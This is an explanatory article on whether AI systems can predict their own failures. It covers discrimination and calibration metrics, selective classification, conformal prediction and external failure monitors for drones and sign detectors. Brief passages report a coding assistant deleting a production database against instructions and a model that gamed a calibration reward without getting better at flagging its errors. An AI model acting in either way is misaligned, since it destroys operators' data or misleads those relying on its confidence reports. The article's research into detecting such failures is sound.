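# Can an AI Model Reliably Predict When It Is About to Fail?

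## What failure prediction is and how it is measured

Failure prediction means estimating how likely a particular output of an AI system is to be wrong. The system may be an image classifier, a chatbot, a robot or an agent (a language model that uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps). Accuracy measures how often a system is right across many inputs, so it is little help to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that two agents can have the same error rate even though one fails on a recognisable set of tasks and the other fails at random. People can plan around the failures only in the first case.

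*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set out failure prediction as a standard task, in which the goal is to predict whether a trained classifier will get a new input wrong. The baseline method used only the probability that the classifier assigned to its chosen answer. This probability was a poor estimate of the chance that the answer was correct. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave its answer a 91% probability when fed random noise. But across image, text and speech tasks, the probability tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and this difference was enough to identify many of the errors.

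### Failures, scores and thresholds

For measurement, each output counts as either a failure or a success. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) label each classifier output 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is correct. A chatbot's answer may be judged by whether it matches a reference answer, and a coding agent's program by whether it passes a set of tests.

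A failure predictor is anything that scores how likely an output is to be wrong. Most researchers use the reverse, a confidence score, which is higher when the output is more likely to be right. Any number that tends to be lower when the system is wrong can serve as a confidence score, even if it isn't a probability. A threshold turns the score into a decision. In Jaeger and colleagues' scheme, the system releases outputs whose scores reach the threshold and filters out the rest. Raising the threshold stops more failures but also blocks more correct outputs.

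The labels can be wrong, which distorts any measure computed from them. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident if it is marked wrong because of a faulty answer key. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Nearly all the agents' confidence scores were better on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

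### Who predicts, and when

The score can come from the system itself, as when a language model writes that it is 80% sure. It can also come from a monitor, a separate model that has learned from past cases what tends to precede another system's errors. A third source is the system's internal states, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer and position while processing an input. A small classifier called a probe uses these numbers to predict whether the system's output is correct. For language models, *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of signal: the probabilities of the individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, agreement among repeated answers, probes, and the model's stated confidence.

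The score can also be produced at different times. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models for estimates before coding tasks, after each step of longer ones, and after the model had submitted its work. An advance estimate can prevent a doomed attempt, but one made afterwards can only be used to withhold the result or have it checked, which is too late for some actions. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

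Estimates made before and after an attempt also concern different quantities. In the notation of Finlay and colleagues, the advance estimate is P(correct | task), the chance that the model will solve the task. The later estimate is P(correct | task, reasoning, answer), the chance that this particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in six tries out of ten. All ten tries start from the same prompt, so the ideal advance estimate is 60% for each, and no advance estimate can distinguish the six successes from the four failures. An estimate made after each attempt could, in principle, tell them apart.

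*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares a model's confidence before and after it solves a problem. In mathematics, the confidence scores Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave beforehand ranked its right answers above its wrong ones no better than chance. The scores it gave afterwards ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 79% of the time. The gain was modest for factual recall, which would make sense if recall leaves little working to inspect.

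Researchers also have to make sure the prediction comes before the attempt. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so they could solve an entire short task in hidden working and then "predict" the result. For short tasks, Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero.

### Discrimination and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well it separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

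Two hypothetical models show that a model can have one of these properties without the other. Each answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Model A gives every answer 90% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help find the 100 errors because they are all the same. Model B gives each right answer 99% confidence and each wrong one 95%. It is overconfident, especially on its errors, but someone who knows this pattern can set a threshold at 97% and flag every error without flagging any right answers.

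Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on how the score is used. Jaeger and colleagues argue that only ranking matters when the score is just used to sort cases above and below a cut-off, because the operator can choose the cut-off by testing it on past cases. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability, for instance to weigh the chance of success against the consequences of failure.

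Calibration is also much easier to fix of the two. Guo and colleagues found that the most effective fix was often temperature scaling, which uses a single number fitted on past cases to make all of a classifier's probabilities less or more extreme. Model B needs only a correction of this kind, a table that converts its scores into calibrated ones. No such correction can help model A, because its scores contain no information about which answers are wrong.

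### AUROC, calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of one group that clears the threshold against the share of the other group that does so, at every possible threshold. The area under it has a simpler meaning: it is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. One can compute it by counting pairs:

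AUROC = (pairs in which the success scores higher + half the tied pairs) ÷ (number of successes × number of failures)

Suppose a model gives five answers. Three are right, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with confidence 0.7 and 0.3. These form six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable: above 0.9 is excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 good, 0.7 to 0.8 fair, and below 0.7 poor or failing.

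AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for that reason, because language models often state their confidence on the wrong scale. Even when AUROC is high, an answer given with high confidence can be wrong. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of several decision models in English and Portuguese, reports AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96. One of those models was wrong on 6 of the 819 Portuguese answers to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.97.

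For calibration the common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, and aₖ and cₖ are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6, and 45 of the first group and 22 of the second are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

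Finlay and colleagues note that a model can achieve a low ECE by stating its average accuracy as its confidence for every question, even though this gives no hint of which answers are wrong. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that this strategy can earn a lower calibration error than honest, informative forecasts. Training can produce a similar result. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained a language model with a reward that penalised miscalibrated confidence. Its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had learned to shift among a few high values it favoured until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

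The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the five answers above, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.09, and their average is 0.158. Lower is better. The score rewards honesty: if the true chance of success is p, the expected penalty for stating c is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c equals p. It also responds to both calibration and discrimination, which sounds like an advantage until one applies it to the two invented models.

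| | Model A (always 90%) | Model B (99% if right, 95% if wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.086 |
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0903 |

The Brier score barely distinguishes predictor A, which finds no errors, from predictor B, which finds all of them. Relabelling B's two values as 100% and 0% would reduce its score to zero, but no relabelling would improve A's. The score also depends on how hard the tasks are. A model that is right 99% of the time and always states 99% confidence scores about 0.01, even though it cannot spot its errors.

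AUROC is therefore the most informative of the three measures for judging whether a model can predict failure, and improved calibration can be misleading. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for general assistants, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) likewise reports a persistent trade-off, in which the methods that rank answers best do not produce the best-calibrated scores.

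### Why rare failures are hard to flag

AUROC does not account for the base rate, which is how often the system fails overall. Suppose a system fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks. A failure predictor catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of the successes. Now suppose the system improves until it fails on only 10 of 1,000 tasks, while the predictor's two rates stay the same.

| | 100 failures in 1,000 tasks | 10 failures in 1,000 tasks |
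|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 80 | 8 |
| Failures missed | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Total alarms | 170 | 107 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 47% | 7.5% |

In the first case a reviewer checks about two alarms for each failure found, and in the second about thirteen. For half the alarms to be real in the second case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%. The share of alarms that are real is the precision. If π is the share of tasks that fail, H the share of failures caught and F the false-alarm rate, then

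precision = πH ÷ (πH + (1 − π)F)

and when π is small, the false alarms dominate the sum. Plain accuracy hides the problem: a predictor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time in the second case.

People routinely get this wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) describes the same arithmetic in breast cancer screening. If 1% of women have the disease, and a test catches 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of positive results are right. Physicians often answer 80% instead, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

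Published results show the effect. On handwritten digits, where the classifier erred on 1.7% of images, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline reached an AUROC of 97%, but its precision in flagging errors, averaged over thresholds, was only 48%. On a harder set of photographs with a 21% error rate, AUROC was lower (87%) but average precision was higher (62%). The base rate can also reverse a comparison between two tools. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that if 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble whose false-alarm rate is about nine times higher.

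False alarms take time to check, and they also cause other problems. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) lists lost trust and alarm fatigue, in which people who have seen too many false alarms begin to ignore real ones.

### What "reliably" requires

A reliable predictor must at least catch enough failures at a false-alarm rate its users can tolerate. The acceptable levels depend on the use. In two examples from Jaeger and colleagues, an operator might decide to send at most 20% of cases to a person, or to let through no more than 5% errors. An AUROC alone does not show whether a predictor meets either target, so it has to be reported with the share of failures caught, the false-alarm rate and the base rate.

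A failure predictor also has to work on new kinds of input. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to fit a system or its failure predictor and the inputs it receives in use. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. It may receive a blurred photograph, a breed of ape absent from its training data, or a picture of a house number, for which neither answer is right. The predictor may fail on the same inputs as the system. When Jaeger and colleagues used ordinary images to set a threshold that capped the error rate, the rate stayed under the cap on further images from the same source but began to exceed it as the researchers corrupted the images.

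Finally, the signals have to stay reliable after further training. Each update to a model can change how its stated confidence or internal states relate to whether its answers are correct. The risk grows when developers use the failure score itself as a training target, because the model can learn to produce better scores without its errors becoming easier to find. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores could create a false sense of security. A threshold chosen for one version of a model may therefore not work for the next, and developers can't know until they test it again.

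## Withholding the answers a classifier is least sure of

Selective prediction is the simplest use of a confidence score. The system answers only when the score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, which usually means handing the case to a person. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, such as the species of an animal in a photograph.

Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

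selective risk = wrong answers released ÷ all answers released

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and a threshold withholds 200 of its answers, 70 of them wrong. Coverage is then 80%, and selective risk falls from 10% to 30/800, or 3.75%. The system also withholds 130 correct answers.

### Chow's rule

When the costs are known, simple arithmetic shows when to abstain. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing and abstaining cost d, which might stand for a reviewer's time. Let p be the probability of the most likely label. Answering with that label has an expected cost of 1 − p, and any other label would cost at least as much. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when d < 1 − p, which is the same as

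p < 1 − d

If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for abstaining, the classifier should answer only when its top label has a probability above 80%. At 70%, the expected penalty would be 0.3 for answering and 0.2 for abstaining. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, and no other rule has a lower expected penalty. With only two labels, abstaining never lowers the expected penalty if the penalty for abstaining is 0.5 or more, because the more likely label is right at least half the time.

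The rule does not require an exact probability. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) that when d is 0.2, a top label with a probability of 88% is treated the same as one with 96%, because both are above 80%. They therefore train classifiers to learn only whether the top label's probability is above the threshold.

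Even so, the rule is hard to apply. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that it is optimal only if the true probabilities are known, which they never are in practice. The costs can be just as hard to determine. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver, where the cost of a handover relative to a mistake is hard to specify. Its method instead lets the user choose an acceptable error rate, and looks for the threshold that meets it with the most coverage.

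### The softmax score and its weakness

Most neural classifiers already produce numbers that look like probabilities. The last layer gives each label j a raw score zⱼ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The largest of these numbers is the usual confidence score, known as the softmax response or maximum softmax probability.

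The top label's probability can be high on a wrong answer because it depends only on how far that label's logit is above the others. Logits of 10, 7 and 7 give the top label a probability of 91%, and so do logits of 3, 0 and 0, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The probabilities also add up to 1 even if the input contains little evidence for any label or its true label isn't on the list. The exponential turns small leads into high probabilities. With two labels, a lead of 3 gives 95% and a lead of 6 gives 99.8%. If most training photographs of wolves showed snow, snow behind a husky could raise the logit for "wolf" enough to produce a confident error.

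Even so, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the score tends to be lower when the classifier is wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation for this, but they offered a clue from a classifier of handwritten digits. The neurons in its second-to-last layer that responded strongly to real 8s responded much more weakly to other digits it had mislabelled as 8s.

They also compared the softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random units switched off and treats variation in the output as a sign of uncertainty. The two methods did equally well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. On ImageNet, a harder set with 1,000 classes, the softmax score was clearly better. When the system answered on 60% of the images, its error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout. In a larger comparison,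 Jaeger and colleagues also found the softmax score hard to beat.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

One way to set the threshold is to find the lowest one that keeps the error rate among accepted cases under the target on past cases with known answers, but that low error rate may be luck. If a threshold accepts 100 past cases with no errors, the true error rate could easily be 1% or 2%.

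Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for luck by using an upper bound on the true error rate. Suppose a threshold accepts n past cases, of which k are wrong. The bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would occur with only a small probability δ:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. With no errors in 100 cases and δ = 5%, this reduces to (1 − b)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so b is about 3%. With no errors in 1,000 cases it is about 0.3%.

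Their algorithm sorts the past cases by confidence and tries the middle score as a threshold. If the bound is below the target error rate, the algorithm tries a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range, so 5,000 cases need 13 steps. The bound at each step could be wrong, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of steps to keep the chance that any of the bounds is wrong below δ.

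Geifman and El-Yaniv used half of each dataset's validation images to set thresholds and the other half to test them. The ImageNet results below are for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

| Images | Target error | Error on test half | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 1.9% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 4.1% | 44.5% |
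| ImageNet | 2% | 1.6% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 4.7% | 48.8% |

The error rate met the target every time, but the share of images withheld varied greatly. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was already right on 93.5% of images, so a 5% error target meant withholding very few. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 got about a quarter of images wrong when it answered nearly all of them, and meeting the same target meant withholding half.

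However, Geifman and El-Yaniv's 99.9% certainty in these results looks too strong. For a 1% error target on CIFAR-10, their threshold accepted about 3,900 of the images used to set it, with about 31 errors. With those counts, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5% on the error rate, but they report 0.99%. The error rates on the test half are better evidence than the stated bounds.

### Conformal prediction

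Conformal prediction sets a threshold by counting ranks. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer described it in a 2005 book. In its common form for classifiers, the system gives a set of labels for each input, and the method limits how often the true label is missing from the set. It has four steps:

1. Take n past cases that the classifier did not train on and whose true labels are known.
2. Give each case a strangeness score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label.
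3. Choose an error allowance α, rank the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For a new input, include every label whose strangeness score is at most q.

With 99 past cases and an error allowance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th-ranked score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A photograph that the classifier rates 55% leopard, 40% jaguar and 5% cheetah gets the set {leopard, jaguar}, while one that it rates 90% leopard gets {leopard}. A selective system can answer when the set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise.

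The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 past ones, its true label's strangeness score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, in which case the set contains the true label. The argument works for any classifier, although a poor one will produce large sets. With a 10% allowance, the method needs at least nine past cases. With fewer, k is larger than n, and the set must include every label for the guarantee to hold.

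The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it does not cap selective risk. Of 1,000 new photographs, about 100 may get a set without the true label. If the system answers on only 500 photographs and those include all 100 misses, a fifth of its answers are wrong. The guarantee also averages over possible samples of past cases. For any particular sample of 99, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is stricter in both respects, because it limits the error rate among released answers and should hold for all but a fraction δ of possible samples.

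The same counting can limit missed failures. If we rank the confidence scores of 99 past failures from lowest to highest and flag every new output that scores no higher than the 90th, a new failure from the same source has at least a 90% chance of being flagged. The rule doesn't limit false alarms, so if successes score as low as failures, it will flag most of them too.

### New cases must resemble past ones

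Both methods assume that past and new cases come from the same source. If a hospital sets a threshold on scans of adults and then uses it on scans of children, neither guarantee applies. The formulas cannot reveal the problem, because they use only the past cases.

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, use past cases to calculate the lowest coverage a threshold should give if the inputs haven't changed. If coverage on recent inputs repeatedly falls below that level, the inputs have probably changed. The check doesn't need the correct answers, which are often unavailable in use. But it works on groups of inputs, so it can't flag a single unusual one. It may also miss a shift that makes the classifier confidently wrong, because coverage then stays high.

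### The best possible result

Even an ideal confidence score could not remove every error at every level of coverage. Suppose a classifier has overall accuracy a and answers on a share c of inputs. The ideal score would rank every right answer above every wrong one. The system would then make no errors until it ran out of right answers, after which every further answer would be wrong:

best accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

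A classifier that is right on 800 of 1,000 inputs could at best do as follows:

| Coverage | Answers released | Right answers | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| 80% | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| 90% | 900 | 800 | 88.9% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the shortfall from this curve the selective classification gap. If the classifier above had 92% accuracy at 80% coverage, its gap there would be eight percentage points. The average gap over all levels of coverage is zero for a perfect ranking. If a score ranked answers at random, accuracy would be *a* at every level of coverage and the average gap would be −*a* ln *a*, or about 0.18 for *a* = 0.8.

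### Why real classifiers fall short

Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five parts:

| Part | Meaning | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent noise | Errors that even the best classifier would make, because the input does not settle the label | Cleaner labels, if the fault is in the labelling |
| Limited model | The classifier's shortfall from the best possible one | A larger or better model |
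| Wrong ranking | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | A better confidence score |
| Small samples | Chance variation in the measurements | More test cases (four times as many halve it) |
| Remainder | Imperfect training, tied scores, a badly placed threshold and distribution shift | Better engineering, and adapting the model to new inputs |

Suppose a classifier has a 95% chance of being right on each of 500 easy inputs and a 65% chance on each of 500 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 80%. At 50% coverage, the best-possible curve is at 100%. A score that ranked every easy input above every hard one would give 95% accuracy, and the missing five points come from noise or the limits of the model. If the ranking instead led to 400 easy inputs and 100 hard ones being accepted, accuracy would be 89%, and the further six-point loss would be ranking error.

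The sum is only an upper limit, so it can be larger than the gap. The parts also interact. A larger model often gets more answers right and also ranks its answers better, so it can be hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from each part.

Rabanser and Papernot tested the parts one at a time. They began with a toy problem, separating two interlocking crescents of points. Accuracy fell further below the best-possible curve when they blurred the crescents into each other, and moved closer to it when they replaced a linear model with a small neural network. Results on photographs were similar. Accuracy was lower at each level of coverage on images that human labellers disagreed about, and larger networks had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars, a set of photographs of 196 kinds of car.

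They tested distribution shift by moving and distorting the crescents, corrupting photographs with noise, blur and simulated weather, and running a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital outside its training data. The gap widened as the shifts grew stronger. Abstaining no longer singled out the inputs that were hard for the classifiers, and the classifiers gave wrong answers with high confidence.

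Rabanser and Papernot also ran a smaller multiple-choice test on two language models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The confidence score was the softmax probability of the first token of the answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy was 56.2% for the smaller model and 68.9% for the larger, and the average gap fell from 0.114 to 0.091. They take this as evidence that larger models have smaller gaps. But a random ranking would have left gaps of about 0.324 and 0.257 at those accuracies. Both models' gaps were about 35% of the random level, so the larger model's confidence was no better at picking out its errors.

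Noise had a larger effect. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller model's average gap was 0.018 on the least noisy quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random ranking has an average gap of at most about 0.37, whatever the model's accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the score was little better than a random ranking. Rabanser and Papernot measured noise partly by whether language models agreed with people, so the noisiest quarter may include questions that are clear to people but hard for models.

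### Rescaling the scores and reordering them

At a given coverage, meaning the share of inputs answered, the ranking of the scores alone determines which inputs are selected, so better calibration does little to improve the selection. If an operator wants answers on the 80% of inputs with the highest scores, a correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same inputs in the top 80%. Chow's rule, however, requires a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of being right.

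Temperature scaling, the common fix for overconfidence, comes close to preserving the order. It divides every logit by a number T before applying the softmax function. With two labels the order of the scores cannot change. With three or more it can, as an example from Rabanser and Papernot shows:

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
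| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input scores higher at T = 1 and lower at T = 3. These swaps happen only with an unusual combination of logits, so they rarely affect the overall result. Some calibration methods make selection worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every score within a range the same value, so the system must choose at random among the tied inputs.

Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), includes the same study and gives figures for three networks on CIFAR-100. Each cell shows the average gap, then the expected calibration error (ECE).

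| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

In the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but almost none of the gap. Self-adaptive training, which revises doubtful labels during training, reduced the gap slightly. The ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting values, reduced it most, by 16% to 24%. The networks tend to agree on easy inputs and disagree on hard ones, so averaging lowers the scores of the hard inputs and changes how the inputs are ranked. The ensemble takes five times as much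 computation to train and run as a single network. Ensembles also tend to be more accurate than single networks, which narrows the gap by itself, so better ranking may not explain all of the improvement.

Moving from the small network to ResNet-18 cut the gap by more than half, a larger effect than any change of method. Some selective classifiers have an extra component that learns when to abstain. *Towards Better Selective Classification* similarly attributes their good results to better underlying classifiers rather than to that component, and gets better results by selecting with the classifier's own scores.

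Rabanser and Papernot also checked whether the networks contained information about their errors that the softmax score missed. They trained a small second network to predict ResNet-18's errors from the values in its second-to-last layer, and compared its squared error with that of the softmax score. The second network had little advantage on CIFAR-10 but a clear one on CIFAR-100, even after temperature scaling, so general overconfidence can't fully explain what the softmax score missed. It had almost no advantage there over the ensemble or self-adaptive training. On StanfordCars, its advantage over the softmax score was larger, and the ensemble was the only method over which it had little advantage.

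## Separate monitors for vision systems and robots

The small network that Rabanser and Papernot trained to predict ResNet-18's errors was a simple monitor, a separate model that predicts another system's failures. Engineers usually build one in four steps:

1. Run the system on many inputs and record its outputs.
2. Label each output right or wrong, using a reference that won't be available in normal use, such as a more accurate sensor or a person's judgement.
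3. Train a second model to predict those labels.
4. Use cases from outside the training data to choose the score at which the monitor raises an alarm.

Unlike a confidence score, a monitor's score normally rises with the risk of failure, so a high AUROC here means that failures tend to get higher scores than successes.

Some monitors use only the system's input, such as a camera image. They can give a warning before the system produces any output, and they work even if its inner workings are secret. They can learn that blurred or overexposed images often cause errors, but they don't directly measure how the system has processed a particular image. Other monitors use the system's output or internal states. These signals can indicate a problem even when the image looks ordinary, but they are available only once the system is running, and engineers have to fit a new monitor to each system.

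### A forest drone

*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang and colleagues, 2014) described ALERT, an early input-only monitor that predicted from an image whether a vision system would fail on it. ALERT used a support vector machine, a standard method for fitting a simple boundary or trend to labelled examples.

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to a small drone that flew through dense forest using a single forward-facing camera. The drone's software estimated distances from successive frames and built a map of the trees ahead. It then scored 78 possible five-metre paths for collision risk. An error in the map could make a path through a tree look clear.

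To label the drone's errors without marking images by hand, the researchers mounted a stereo camera beside the ordinary one and ran both systems during the same flights. A stereo camera measures depth from the difference between two views, so its map was more reliable, and the researchers treated its results as correct. They scored each image by the share of paths that the drone's own software had correctly classified as safe or unsafe. If the two systems agreed on 60 of the 78 paths, the image scored 0.77.

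The researchers collected 60,000 images in summer and winter, at sites with different light and tree density, and trained the monitor on 50,000 of them. They kept continuous stretches of video together when setting aside the other 10,000 for testing, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a random split would have put near-copies of the training images in the test set.

The monitor was a neural network with two streams. One took a single frame and could detect problems such as bad exposure. The other took the apparent motion of each pixel across several frames, which shows sudden turns. The network combined the two into one list of features, which a support vector machine converted into a failure score between 0 and 1. When the score was above 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and moved for three seconds without turning, because rotation and changes in exposure were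 known weaknesses of its vision software. It resumed normal flight when the score fell.

For the main test, Daftry and colleagues used a curve that Zhang and colleagues had introduced. They sorted the test images from most to least reliable according to the monitor, then measured the average depth error on the top part of the list as they varied how much of it they kept. The curve plots selective risk against coverage, with depth error in place of wrong labels, and is flat if the monitor is useless.

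The monitor did much better than chance, and better than the drone software's own uncertainty estimate, which was the average variance of its depth measurements. The researchers repeated the test with two other methods of estimating depth. The less accurate method's own uncertainty estimate was close to useless for finding bad images, but the monitor still worked well. A method that estimates distances poorly may also estimate their uncertainty poorly, and a monitor that uses only the input doesn't depend on that estimate.

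At 1.5 metres per second, the drone covered more than 1,000 metres on average, or about eleven minutes of flying, before the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. It flew further with the monitor and emergency manoeuvres than with neither, and the difference was larger where the trees were dense. Some of this improvement may have come from the manoeuvres rather than the monitor. The monitor raised alarms at overexposed images, fast rotations and unfamiliar open ground, but the researchers could not count false alarms because the drone carried no stereo reference on these flights.

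### Missed traffic signs

When a driving system overlooks a stop sign, it produces no detection of the sign, so there is no confidence score to check. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) presents a monitor for this kind of error.

Their sign detector proposed possible signs and discarded those that scored below 0.5. It missed 25% of the signs in Belgian road images, about 50% in simulated rain and about 60% in simulated fog. A lower cut-off would have recovered some of these signs, but to bring the miss rate back to 25% in rain or fog, the detector would have had to accept every proposal.

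The monitor looked for missed signs using the detector's internal feature maps, which are grids of numbers that correspond to parts of the image. When the detector overlooked a sign, these maps were usually still active at the sign's location, but they were also active in other places where there was no sign. The researchers collected the active regions where the detector had reported nothing, and labelled a region a failure if it overlapped sufficiently with a real sign. They described each region by 4,640 numbers, each the strongest activity in one channel of the feature maps, and trained a small classifier to separate missed signs from harmless activity.

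They compared it with an image classifier they had trained on the detector's discarded proposals. The table shows the share of alarms that were real when each method caught 80% of the failures.

| Belgian test images | Monitor using internal features | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 49% |
| Simulated rain | 89% | 41% |
| Simulated fog | 76.5% | 26% |

The monitor's figure was 91% on German roads in clear weather, even though the researchers had trained both it and the sign detector only on Belgian images.

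In the drone study, an input-only monitor beat a signal from inside the system, but that signal was a single number, the variance, which nobody had fitted to past failures. Rahman and colleagues trained both methods in the table on labelled failures, and the internal features were more informative than the image. The size of the gap is less certain, because the methods checked different sets of candidate regions. The 80% also appears to count only missed signs that left an active region in the detector, so it would exclude signs that left no trace there, which the monitor could not catch.

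### Learning from human takeovers

When a safety driver or robot operator takes control, the takeover can serve as a failure label for what the machine was doing just before. The label is imperfect because a cautious operator may step in when nothing was about to go wrong, and afterwards nobody can tell what the machine would have done.

In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022) used interventions of this kind, from a person or a supervising sensor, to help mobile robots choose safer routes. Earlier planners counted how often a robot had failed on each stretch of its map. They needed many trips, and some failures, to estimate the risk of a stretch, and those counts didn't carry over to a new building. The new planner also estimates risk from camera images, so it can mark a stretch as risky before the robot has failed there.

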